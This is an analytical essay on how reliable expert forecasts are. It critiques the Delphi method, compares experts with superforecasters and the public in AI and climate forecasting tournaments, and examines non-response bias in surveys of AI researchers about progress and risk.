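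In a course on computers and society, Sackman asked students to put Gordon and Helmer's automation and science events in the order they expected them to happen. He then calculated how well each student's order matched the panel's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A student who dated every event thirty years later than the panel would have scored 1. Even at a score of 0.70, roughly a quarter of all pairs of events are in the opposite order. Many of the other pairs may have been easy, since almost anyone would expect reliable weather forecasts before chemical control over heredity. The students also answered about six years after the panel. Sackman knew the exercise was informal and claimed no validity for it, but he used it to introduce his central hypothesis.

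Bedford's experts and housewives may have agreed because both groups knew something relevant, not because knowledge made no difference. The experts came from communications, consumer behaviour, sociology and the study of the future. The housewives knew how households spent their time and money, and they were likely customers for the services. Sackman should have noticed this explanation, given how strongly he felt about matching skills to questions.

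Reisman's laypeople and experts judged the value of services, so no later event could show who was right. The same is true of the values study that Welty repeated with students, and he limited his conclusion to forecasts that depend on cultural values. McGregor and Cantril found that people's predictions followed their attitudes to the subject, which fits this conclusion. Sackman extended the conclusion to "a wide variety of social, economic, and technological phenomena", for which he had much less evidence.

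### Two small leads for the better informed

Sackman dismissed Kaplan's six-point difference because it was small and not statistically significant. With 13 people in each half, a six-point gap is significant at the 5% level only if individual scores have a standard deviation below about 7.4 points. If the standard deviation was ten points, a study of this size would miss a real six-point advantage about two times in three. The result is therefore consistent with either no advantage or a useful one. It is also weak evidence about specialists, because the researchers divided people by their scores on a test of general knowledge about science and current social problems.

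Campbell's result is stronger than Sackman allowed. If experience made no difference, each of the 30 comparisons that did not end in a tie would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is about 10%, which is the level Sackman reported. But the question was whether experience helps, and the chance that the experienced group would win 20 or more times by luck is just under 5%. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but they weren't, because economic indicators tend to move together. The study also had only two seminar groups, which may have differed in more than experience. It is therefore weak evidence that experienced forecasters do better.

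Campbell and Dalkey also tested people's ratings of their own competence. In Campbell's study, the typical correlation between self-confidence and accuracy did not differ significantly from zero. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran later reported that self-ratings could improve a group's estimates, but only when they compared subgroups of at least seven people whose ratings didn't overlap. Sackman objected that they had chosen these conditions after the fact. Even if he was right, the failure of self-ratings shows that people judge their own expertise poorly, not that expertise is useless.

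Sackman's best evidence for comparing expert forecasts with a simple rule came from economics. Zarnowitz had examined eight sets of professional forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963. Their average error was $10 billion, or about 2%. Assuming that GNP would rise by as much as it had the previous year would have given an average error of $12 billion. Sackman called the two results effectively the same, although the professionals' error was a sixth smaller. Whether that difference justifies their fees depends on what the forecast is for, but a client can't judge this without knowing how well the simple rule does.

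His conclusion that experts and non-experts were consistently "indistinguishable" therefore went beyond his data. To show that two groups forecast equally well, a researcher has to decide how large a difference would matter and then run a study big enough to rule it out. None of the studies he cited did this. He did show that Delphi's organisers had assumed an advantage that nobody had demonstrated.

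### Experts in AI research

ESPAI's definition of an expert answers the charge that nobody can tell who the experts are, because anyone can use it to draw up the same list. The 2023 survey counted as an expert anyone who had published in the previous year at one of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. Grace and colleagues also looked separately at the 58% of respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two venues of the 2022 survey. This group's opinions were very similar to the full sample's, so the exact choice of venues doesn't seem to matter much.

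Under this definition, a student with one paper on medical images counts as much as the head of a large laboratory. Researchers whose employers keep their work secret don't count unless they have also published, even though they may know the most about the newest systems.

A replicable definition of "expert" can also select people with the wrong knowledge for forecasting. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and say they may lack general forecasting skill or an understanding of the non-technical influences on AI.

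Answering the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) requires knowledge well beyond machine learning. People who publish in the field have a good sense of how fast at least one part of it is moving. But FAOL covers every occupation, so a forecaster also has to know what workers such as surgeons and salespeople do, and how quickly robots are gaining the necessary dexterity. The machines must be cheaper than people, so the forecaster also has to estimate future wages and the prices of hardware and energy. Because respondents are told to think about feasibility, they don't need to predict whether employers and governments will accept the machines, but they do need to predict whether investors will keep funding research for several decades and whether a war will interrupt it. Finally, they have to turn all this into probabilities that are neither overconfident nor underconfident.

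No profession teaches this combination. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers are still among the people best placed to make an informed guess, because they know the technology and its past progress. This argument is convincing for the narrow tasks closest to their work, such as having an AI system fine-tune a language model on its own, but less so for FAOL, which also involves subjects other than AI research.

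LEAP deals with the problem by recruiting from several professions. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy institutes. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the four groups' beliefs, though one might expect their forecasts to differ if each profession knew something the others didn't. Economists may know nothing about AI's future that computer scientists don't, or all four groups may follow the same news and published trends. As with Bedford's housewives, agreement alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

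The disagreements are between members of the same profession. RAND returned to the subject in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, where Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observed that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive. A respondent's profession is thus a poor guide to what they will predict, just as credentials were for Tetlock's cold war analysts. Somebody has to score the predictions to find out whose deserve more trust.

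### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has evaluated the forecasts from a tournament it held from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, who made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the institute published its evaluation in September 2025.

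Four of the outcomes concerned AI. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

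| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' forecasts were closer every time, but an average of about 25% is still poor for four events that all happened. The four results are also weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because all four events resulted from the same improvement in language models.

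Two climate questions suggest another reason for caution, because superforecasters came closer than experts on both. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

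In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did. People who work on a technology may simply tend to expect a lot of it, as the organisers of one Delphi study of computer systems suspected of their own panel. Their forecasts would then look more accurate in a field that advances unexpectedly fast than in one that disappoints. The AI experts may also have understood something that the superforecasters missed, but these results can't separate knowledge from enthusiasm. A better test would include AI developments that fell short of expectations, to see whether the experts foresaw those too.

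Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. This partly supports Sackman, because superforecasters are generalists. But they are not typical laypeople, since researchers choose them for their skill at forecasting.

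A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, about the distance from the middle of the field to the 3rd percentile. Some of this gap may have come from the tournament itself, which rewarded accuracy and gave participants months to compare arguments. Even so, the result is far from the equality that Sackman inferred between experts and the public.

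Later evidence gives more support to his point about simple rules. Individual participants forecast no better than a program that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have been a bad way to predict AI test scores.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. That is more than five times the largest gap between the groups of participants, so for these short-term questions, combining many forecasts mattered much more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Extending the trend still did at least as well as the median.

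### The newer LEAP forecasts

LEAP's forecasters have had less time to be proved right or wrong, but AI progress has already overtaken several of their predictions. In the fourth wave, in November and December 2025, they predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. With only 15 problems, each was worth almost seven points, so luck could have changed the score noticeably, but hardly by enough to explain an error of five years.

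The institute adds that experts and superforecasters gave similar forecasts on most questions, and that when they disagreed, experts tended to expect more progress. Progress has generally been faster than either group expected, so the experts' forecasts should have been more accurate.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked LEAP and other forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast that AI would score 32% on the mathematics test FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panelists expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of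 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd chose which forecasts to examine and had argued in 2025 that AGI might come by 2030, so this isn't a neutral scoring of the whole panel. But the tournament also ranked experts above superforecasters.

Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too soon, and only slightly. What they promised in six months generally took six to 18 months. Sackman distrusted panelists with an interest in promoting their field, but these leaders, who had the largest interest, made some of the better forecasts. They also knew the most about their companies' unreleased systems.

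Knowledge of AI research was less help in anticipating progress in mathematics. In ESPAI's 2024 survey, whose results are on AI Impacts' website, the researchers' median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd, who had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before.

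By LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the difference between experts and superforecasters had shrunk. One question concerned the longest software tasks that AI can complete with 80% success, as measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Task length is the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed, passing the public's forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

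On a longer-range version of the question, superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, earlier than experts (2030) or the public (2037).

The superforecasters had also revised their views more than the experts had. Panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the two groups fell by about half, as the superforecasters' average rose to about where the experts' had been in 2025. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

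In the 2022 tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks to humanity, so the scores don't show whose long-term estimates to prefer. In 2030, the institute will resolve a broader question from the tournament by recording whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

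## Do the people who answer represent the people who were asked?

An organiser can choose a sensible population of experts and still misreport its opinions if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. Survey researchers call this non-response bias. Delphi's critics worried about it in the 1970s, but they worried more about how the experts were chosen. A Delphi director usually had a list of people to invite but no defined population.

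### Panels of acquaintances

Under the 1966 testing standards, publishers were supposed to base their norms on a well-planned sample, not mainly on whoever was available. Sackman thought Delphi directors tended to rely on whoever was available. Acquaintances and the people they recommend are quick to find and seldom refuse, while a director who invites strangers may lose most of them. But panelists recruited through acquaintances probably have similar backgrounds and think alike, and they may share an interest in promoting their field. Sackman wanted directors to have to show that a panel was not drawn from a narrow circle.

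The 1973 asbestos panel is the clearest case, since all its health experts except Dr Selikoff reportedly had ties to the industry. Those ties don't prove that anyone's estimate was wrong. But if Selikoff named the lowest safe level among the health experts, he could have halved his figure without moving their median. A perfect response rate wouldn't have helped, because the organisers had largely settled the balance of opinion when they chose the members.

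Some later advice on recruiting a panel still relies on personal contacts. Hsu and Sandford (2007), in *Minimizing Non-Response in The Delphi Process*, recommend asking a respected figure in the field to name panelists and contact them first, which makes refusals less likely. They think this is unlikely to bias the results, partly because nobody can generalise from a Delphi panel anyway. Their reasoning is consistent, but if they are right, a panel can't show what experts in general expect, which is what planners usually want from a forecast.

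### Panelists who leave

Even hand-picked panels lost many members. Critics complained that often no more than half of those invited answered the first round, and Sackman cited a 1968 study by Kochman in which only 19% did. Gordon and Helmer heard from 82 of about 150 people, or 55%. Turoff and Martino both promoted the method, but dropouts alarmed them enough that they recommended paying panelists.

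Repeated rounds make nonresponse harder to fix. Hsu and Sandford quote Hill and Fowles, who observed in 1975 that the organisers of an ordinary postal survey can keep writing to people until enough have answered. Delphi's organisers apparently felt unable to do this, since each round has to end before the next can start. Most panels have only 15 to 20 members, so each loss matters. Hsu and Sandford suggest telephoning people beforehand and replacing those who decline. This keeps the panel full, but a reader who sees only the final panel can't tell how many people refused or why.

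Dropouts distort the results most when they leave because of their opinions. Bedford found that people who dropped out of his Delphi study were more critical of it than those who stayed, and such dropouts can look like growing agreement. Suppose eight panelists expect an event in 1980, 1982, 1984, 1985, 1987, 1990, 2010 and 2020, and the last two leave because they think the questions are naive. The range of dates shrinks from 40 years to ten, although the other six haven't changed their minds.

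A single-round survey can't produce false convergence in this way, but people can still abandon the questionnaire halfway through, and far more never start it.

### How many AI researchers answer

Most AI researchers who receive these surveys do not answer them. A 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has the lowest response rate in the table, though it had about 50% more respondents than ESPAI's 2023 round.

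| Survey | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% |
| ESPAI, 2016 | 352 | 21% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| ESPAI, 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | About 4,250 | 4% |

Grace and colleagues compare their 15% response rate with Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys. The median rate in that analysis was 26%, but the rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people appeared to be about 10%. By that standard 15% is respectable, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased if the respondents aren't typical of the field.

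Müller and Bostrom's survey had the highest response rate, but the four groups they invited answered at very different rates. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 65% answered, compared with 29% of the hundred most cited AI authors and 10% of the members of a Greek AI association. The conference-goers made up a fifth of the people invited but 42% of those who answered. The median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2040 among conference-goers, 2050 among the most cited authors and 2040 for all four groups combined. People with a special interest in the subject seem to have been more willing to reply, and their answers made the combined median earlier.

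### How far missing answers can move a result

Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents hold some view, and that people who hold it are 1.5 times as likely to answer as people who don't. Dividing the 40 by 1.5 corrects for this and leaves about 27, so the share among everyone asked is 27 out of 87 (27 + 60), or about 31%. If people who hold the view are three times as likely to answer, the 40 becomes about 13, and the share is about 18%.

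These figures depend on a guess about who answers. Without one, little can be learned about the whole population from a survey with a 15% response rate. If 15 of every 100 people invited answer and six of them hold the view, the other 85 might all reject it or all share it, so the true share could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. With the same 40% of respondents holding the view, the range would be about 2% to 98% at a 4% response rate and 20% to 70% at a 50% rate. Going from 4% to 15% therefore helps little by itself. The accuracy of the result depends mainly on whether the decision to answer is related to the opinion.

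The same calculation applies to ESPAI's best-known finding about risk. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The table shows what the true share would be if people who hold this view were more or less likely to answer than everyone else.

| Likelihood that holders of the view answer, relative to others | True share if 40% of respondents hold it | True share if 58% of respondents hold it |
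|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as likely | 50% | 67% |
| Equally likely | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 31% | 48% |
| Three times as likely | 18% | 32% |

The median for the whole field would fall below 5% if worried researchers were about 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. That isn't a large difference, so the exact median is fairly sensitive to who responds. But even if they were three times as likely to answer, nearly a third of the field would still put the risk at 5% or more. Only an extraordinary bias could account for all of the concern the survey found.

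### Writing to everyone

ESPAI's organisers avoid the acquaintance problem by writing to every author they can reach. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from the six publication venues and found email addresses for 20,066, of which 1,607 didn't work. The 15% response rate is based on the remaining 18,459 people. Based on all 21,800, it would be about 13%. In 2022 they split the authors from two venues with another survey and wrote to only half of them. They chose that half at random, so the split shouldn't have favoured any opinion.

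To persuade people to answer, the organisers sent an announcement, an invitation and at least four reminders. They also tested whether money would help by offering $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, to one twentieth of the addresses and nothing to another twentieth. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone.

Payment helps because it gives people a reason to answer that is unrelated to their views on AI, but it doesn't appeal equally to everyone. The questionnaire took a median of about 16 minutes, and $50 for that is good money for a doctoral student but perhaps not worth the trouble for a well-paid researcher at a technology company.

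The invitation also gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks. The organisers wanted to avoid giving people a special reason to accept because they worried about AI, or to refuse because they found such worries silly. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risks, because the invitation included links to earlier ESPAI surveys and some of the organisers' names and affiliations. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to recognise the survey.

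### Which researchers are missing?

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't. The largest difference was in employment, with industry researchers 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

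Such gaps bias a forecast only if the missing people would have answered differently. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one researcher in ten was a woman, so getting more women to answer could not have changed the combined results much.

Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of those whose region of study appears in the HLMI results. If they were 84% as likely to respond as the average, their true share was about 46%. Adding those seven percentage points would make the forecast somewhat less than a year earlier. This is a rough estimate, because the combined date isn't a simple average of the two groups' dates, but the correction is small. Critics usually suspect the survey of exaggerating, whereas this correction would move its forecast even earlier.

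The shortage of industry researchers is more worrying, since some of them know about systems their employers haven't released. Grace and colleagues found no statistically significant link between most background characteristics and people's expectations of HLMI. AI Impacts adds that industry and academic respondents both gave a median risk of at least 5%. That is reassuring about the mix of employers, but the industry researchers who answered may still differ from those who didn't.

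These demographic comparisons can't reveal whether people's opinions of the questions affected who answered. If a woman with 2,000 citations at a Chinese university ignores the survey because she thinks its questions are foolish, and another with the same background answers because she finds them urgent, the demographic figures won't reflect that difference.

### Refusing because of the questions

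Some researchers did refuse for that kind of reason. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions. He liked some of them but thought many came from the perspective of people who regard AI as a threat to human existence. Several questions asked respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

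Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without any explanation of how it would happen, and that this distracted from more urgent problems.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't generally answer strangers who email to ask her for more work. She suggested that the people who do answer have less email or a strong wish to be heard, and so are more junior. The citation figures support her claim about seniority. They give less support to the idea that this changes the results, because the number of citations had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts. But that comparison involved only 229 people, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

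Mitchell also objected that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. A better response rate would not answer this objection, because it concerns who was invited. Both conferences are small compared with the six venues that ESPAI uses, so adding all their authors would probably change the median very little. Reporting their answers separately would make more sense, as Derian and Morize had wanted to do with different kinds of medical expert.

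Scientific American also reports that the organisers, AI Impacts, have received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's campaigns on AI, said some people in the field were uncomfortable with the movement's influence on the agenda. Delphi's critics had a similar fear. Sackman quotes Kopkind, who warned in 1967 that government and corporate elites would monopolise "the business of question-asking".

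Grace told Scientific American that it was probably hard to prevent complaints about the organisers being effective altruists. But she said that she had written one of the better pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct, and that opinions within AI Impacts varied more than people think. She also defended asking about extinction, saying it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider it a real concern.

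AI Impacts replies that funding for such work has been easy to find, so the organisers have little reason to please any funder. Much of the money goes to respondents. Grace adds in the reply that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce the same bias as a favour to the funders.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge that somebody bought the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, who objected to the outlook behind the questions, an objection that would apply equally to unpaid volunteers. Even honest people tend to ask about the things that worry them. The best protection is to let others check the work, and ESPAI's organisers have done far more of this than the Delphi directors whom Sackman criticised. They registered their analysis in advance and published the full questionnaire with the anonymised answers. Critics can use this material to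 recalculate every figure, but not to learn the opinions of people who refused to take part.

AI Impacts reports that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions of the question about extinction, and 97% answered the separate question about extremely bad outcomes. Each person saw only one of the three versions, so only about a quarter of respondents saw the one about the next hundred years. Another complaint, that only a handful of people answered the extinction questions, misunderstands this design.

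### Which checks would detect a refusal like Dietterich's?

The completion figures are the closest evidence on this question, but they cover only people who had already started the survey. In 2023, 95% of them finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts calculates the worst case, in which those who dropped out or skipped a question were always the least worried. The true medians for the two kinds of extinction question would then be at about the 47th and 45th percentiles of the recorded answers, and both would still be 5%.

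That resolves the problem for 2023 but not for 2022, when only 536 of the 738 respondents finished. If the 202 who left were all less worried than the rest, the median for all 738 would be at about the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers, which could well be below 5%. A high completion rate also doesn't show that people accept the questions, since Van Erven's answers count as much as anyone's.

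Another 492 people opened the 2023 questionnaire but answered no questions. They could see up to three pages before they had to respond, and the third mentioned extinction, so anyone who refused after reading the survey itself is probably in this group. AI Impacts considers the possible bias small, but in the worst case it is just large enough to matter. If all 492 would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of people giving them at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%. It is unlikely that all of them left because they thought such outcomes improbable, since people often open a survey and then get distracted.

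The other 15,000 or so never opened the questionnaire, so any who refused on principle must have guessed its contents from the invitation or recognised the organisers. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The combinations of logos all had response rates of 8–9% before reminders, and the affiliations made no systematic difference. She says this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Similar response rates also don't rule out bias, because a logo that attracts ten worried researchers and repels ten sceptics leaves the rate unchanged but biases the answers. To detect that, Grace would have had to compare the groups' answers.

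The 2016 results are better evidence on this point. The median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5%, and hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts then, so sceptics could not have been staying away because of who ran the survey.

AI Impacts relies most on respondents who had thought little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They said that they couldn't remember thinking about the subject or that it had come up in conversation a few times. Their median risk estimate was 5%, the same as for all respondents, so campaigners rushing to take part can't explain the median. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought, which also limits how many could have been campaigners.

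But this check is much better at detecting the effect of enthusiasts who answer than the effect of people like Dietterich who decline. An expert who has considered the arguments about extinction, rejected them and declined the survey is missing from the full sample and wouldn't belong in the low-thought group. That group's median is probably a fair guide to the views of other researchers who have thought little about the subject, since few of them would care enough to refuse. It doesn't show how opinion divides among researchers who have thought a lot about it, who are the most likely to refuse on principle.

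The only direct evidence on refusals comes from 2024, when the organisers let people who declined say why. Twelve out of tens of thousands did. Two said they declined partly to prevent the consequences they expected from such research. One was concerned about campaigning to slow AI, and the other about attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Grace thinks this suggests that about 10% of non-respondents might refuse because of their opinions, but she doubts the true figure is that high and says the effect would be small even if it were.

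Her conclusion holds if the 10% figure is right. Ten per cent of the 2023 non-respondents is 8.5% of everyone invited. If they would all have put the risk below 5%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, about 53% of the field would still put it at 5% or more. But two of the twelve volunteers is 17%, and at that rate the share would be almost exactly half. Twelve people are also far too few to give a reliable estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%, and at 48% only about a third of the field would put the risk at 5% or more.

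Grace suggests a better test: pay some people much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If a large reward persuaded many researchers who would otherwise have refused, and their answers resembled everyone else's, there would be much less reason to suspect bias. The organisers could offer the reward to a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents, which would cost less than paying thousands of people a little more. The 2023 pilot began a comparison like this, with one group that was offered money and one that wasn't, but the organisers later offered the second group the same $50.

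## Do respondents judge independently, and how much thought do they give?

Agreement among fifteen experts means more if each reached the answer alone than if fourteen copied the first. Sackman argued that Delphi respondents answer independently only in the first round. After that, everyone has seen the median, and he thought most people would treat it as the correct answer because they know the organisers will publish the final median as the panel's best estimate. He also suspected that people got tired. By the third or fourth round, a few holdouts may mean another questionnaire for everybody, so even the most stubborn respondents give in.

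### A light that did not move

Sackman's main evidence was an experiment the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. When people look at a fixed point of light in a completely dark room, the light seems to drift, because they have nothing to compare it with. Sherif asked people to estimate how far it moved. They answered alone at first, and their estimates differed. He then put them in groups of two or three for three more sessions, in which each person heard the others' estimates. By the last session, the members of each group gave nearly the same figure. Sherif could also shift the answers himself, for example by telling people they were underestimating the movement.

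Sackman thought the resemblance to Delphi was striking. Delphi answers also tend to stop converging after three or four rounds, and Dalkey had found that medians alone produced as much agreement as medians with reasons. Sackman concluded that group suggestion explained both results. Professor Haythorn, a non-RAND reviewer of Sackman's report, agreed that Delphi's rounds closely resembled the techniques psychologists used to study conformity, and added that such techniques had been shown to harm group decisions.

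An important weakness of the analogy is that Sherif's light never moved, so nobody in the room could know more than anybody else about how far it had moved. Delphi panelists usually know different things about a question that has an answer. If fifteen people are equally well informed and make independent errors, each would do best to adopt the group's average, which gives their own estimate only a fifteenth of the weight. Their estimates would converge as those of Sherif's subjects did, but would typically become more accurate. Sherif's subjects also had to disagree aloud, which Delphi respondents don't.

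Convergence alone therefore can't show whether people are conforming or learning. Experiments with false feedback can't either. OBrien cites three in which researchers gave panels invented results, and the average second-round answer moved towards them. This shows that a dishonest organiser could steer a panel, which is a serious danger. But people who reasonably respected their colleagues' judgment would also have moved, because they didn't know the results were false. Researchers need questions with known answers to tell conformity from learning.

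### What feedback did to the answers

In the spring and summer of 1968, RAND put questions of this kind to students, most of them from the University of California, Los Angeles. Dalkey (1969) reported the results in *The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion*. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students rarely knew the answer, and their first estimates often differed by a factor of 10,000. The table shows how often the group's median moved closer to the truth from one round to the next.

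| What happened between the rounds | Closer | Unchanged | Further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven groups saw their median and quartiles | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| Two groups thought again without feedback | 13 | 11 | 16 |
| The same two groups then saw their median and quartiles | 15 | 14 | 11 |
| One group, which had already had feedback, held discussions in twos and threes | 9 | 3 | 8 |

When the median changed after feedback, it improved 64% of the time, and in each of the eleven groups at least as many medians improved as got worse. Thinking again without feedback didn't help. In the earlier RAND experiment, however, people who were only told to think again did as well as those who received feedback. The newer evidence on this point is also limited. Dalkey wrote that the two groups in the second row definitely improved once they received feedback, but in one of them six medians improved and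 six got worse.

Conformity can make a group more accurate. Dalkey found that students were more likely to change an answer the further it was from the median, and that those who kept their answers had generally been more accurate at the start. Suppose the true figure is 100 and five people say 90, 100, 110, 300 and 400, for an average of 200. If the last two move halfway to the average, they say 250 and 300, and the new average is 170. The group's answer has improved because the two people who knew least moved, even though they learned nothing about the subject.

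The median in this example stays at 110, because it changes only when somebody crosses it. Simple drift towards the median therefore can't account for the 89 improvements in the table. Dalkey also found a weaker tendency: among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more. He couldn't explain it, but suggested that feedback brought out knowledge that people hadn't used the first time. This finding is evidence against Sackman's view that group suggestion explains the whole effect.

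Sackman's doubts about the value of the agreement were better supported. In the first round, the group's average error grew in proportion to the spread of its answers, so the spread was a useful guide to the error. After feedback, groups with the same spread made larger errors than before. Dalkey himself wrote that "too much convergence has occurred". Gordon and Helmer's final ranges were typically five-eighths as wide as their first ones, so a 40-year range would shrink to 25 years. If the median is no more accurate than before, its error is 1.6 times as large relative to the range, and a planner who relies on the range will be overconfident.

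In one experiment, sharing reasons didn't improve accuracy. Students whose second answers lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers had to explain them, and the organisers summarised the explanations for the next round. The group became no more accurate than one that received only the statistics. This poses a problem for Sackman, who thought that argument was what made a consensus authentic. But the organisers didn't let anyone introduce new facts, so the students could share only opinions, and a student learns little from another's guess about telephones in Africa.

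### Did meetings do better?

Dalkey directly compared questionnaires with meetings, using two groups of five graduate students that alternated between the methods. The questionnaires gave the more accurate answer to 13 questions and the meetings to seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four. Sackman also objected that Dalkey had chosen the discussion leaders at random, which people don't do in serious meetings.

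The result was more lopsided in Campbell's 1966 study, where Delphi groups were closer on 13 of 16 economic indicators and the comparison groups on two. Dalkey wrote that the comparison groups could use whatever methods they wished, but if they met under the constraints Sackman described, the result probably overstates Delphi's advantage.

Afterwards, Campbell had all the groups meet to discuss four or five of the indicators. The former Delphi groups gave worse answers than before on seven of nine occasions, while the others improved on six of nine. Discussion may have harmed the Delphi groups because their forecasts were better to begin with and so had more room to get worse. In Farquhar's software study, meetings did better than Delphi, though not significantly.

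Rowe and Wright had many more experiments to draw on when they compared Delphi with other methods in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi was more accurate than "statistical groups", in which researchers combine people's separate answers without giving them feedback, in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. That result would be very unlikely if feedback made no difference. Delphi also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies and lost in one, with two ties, but it had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright warned that laboratory versions of Delphi differed from the original in important ways, including how expert the panelists were.

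An earlier review, Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), *Delphi: A reevaluation of research and theory*, offers a reason to expect small gains. Groups lose accuracy when, for instance, one member dominates, but they can gain it when members learn from each other. Delphi reduces such losses, but the feedback organisers typically supply is so poor that it also removes the chance to learn. For example, panelists who see only the median can find out that others disagree with them, but not what the others know.

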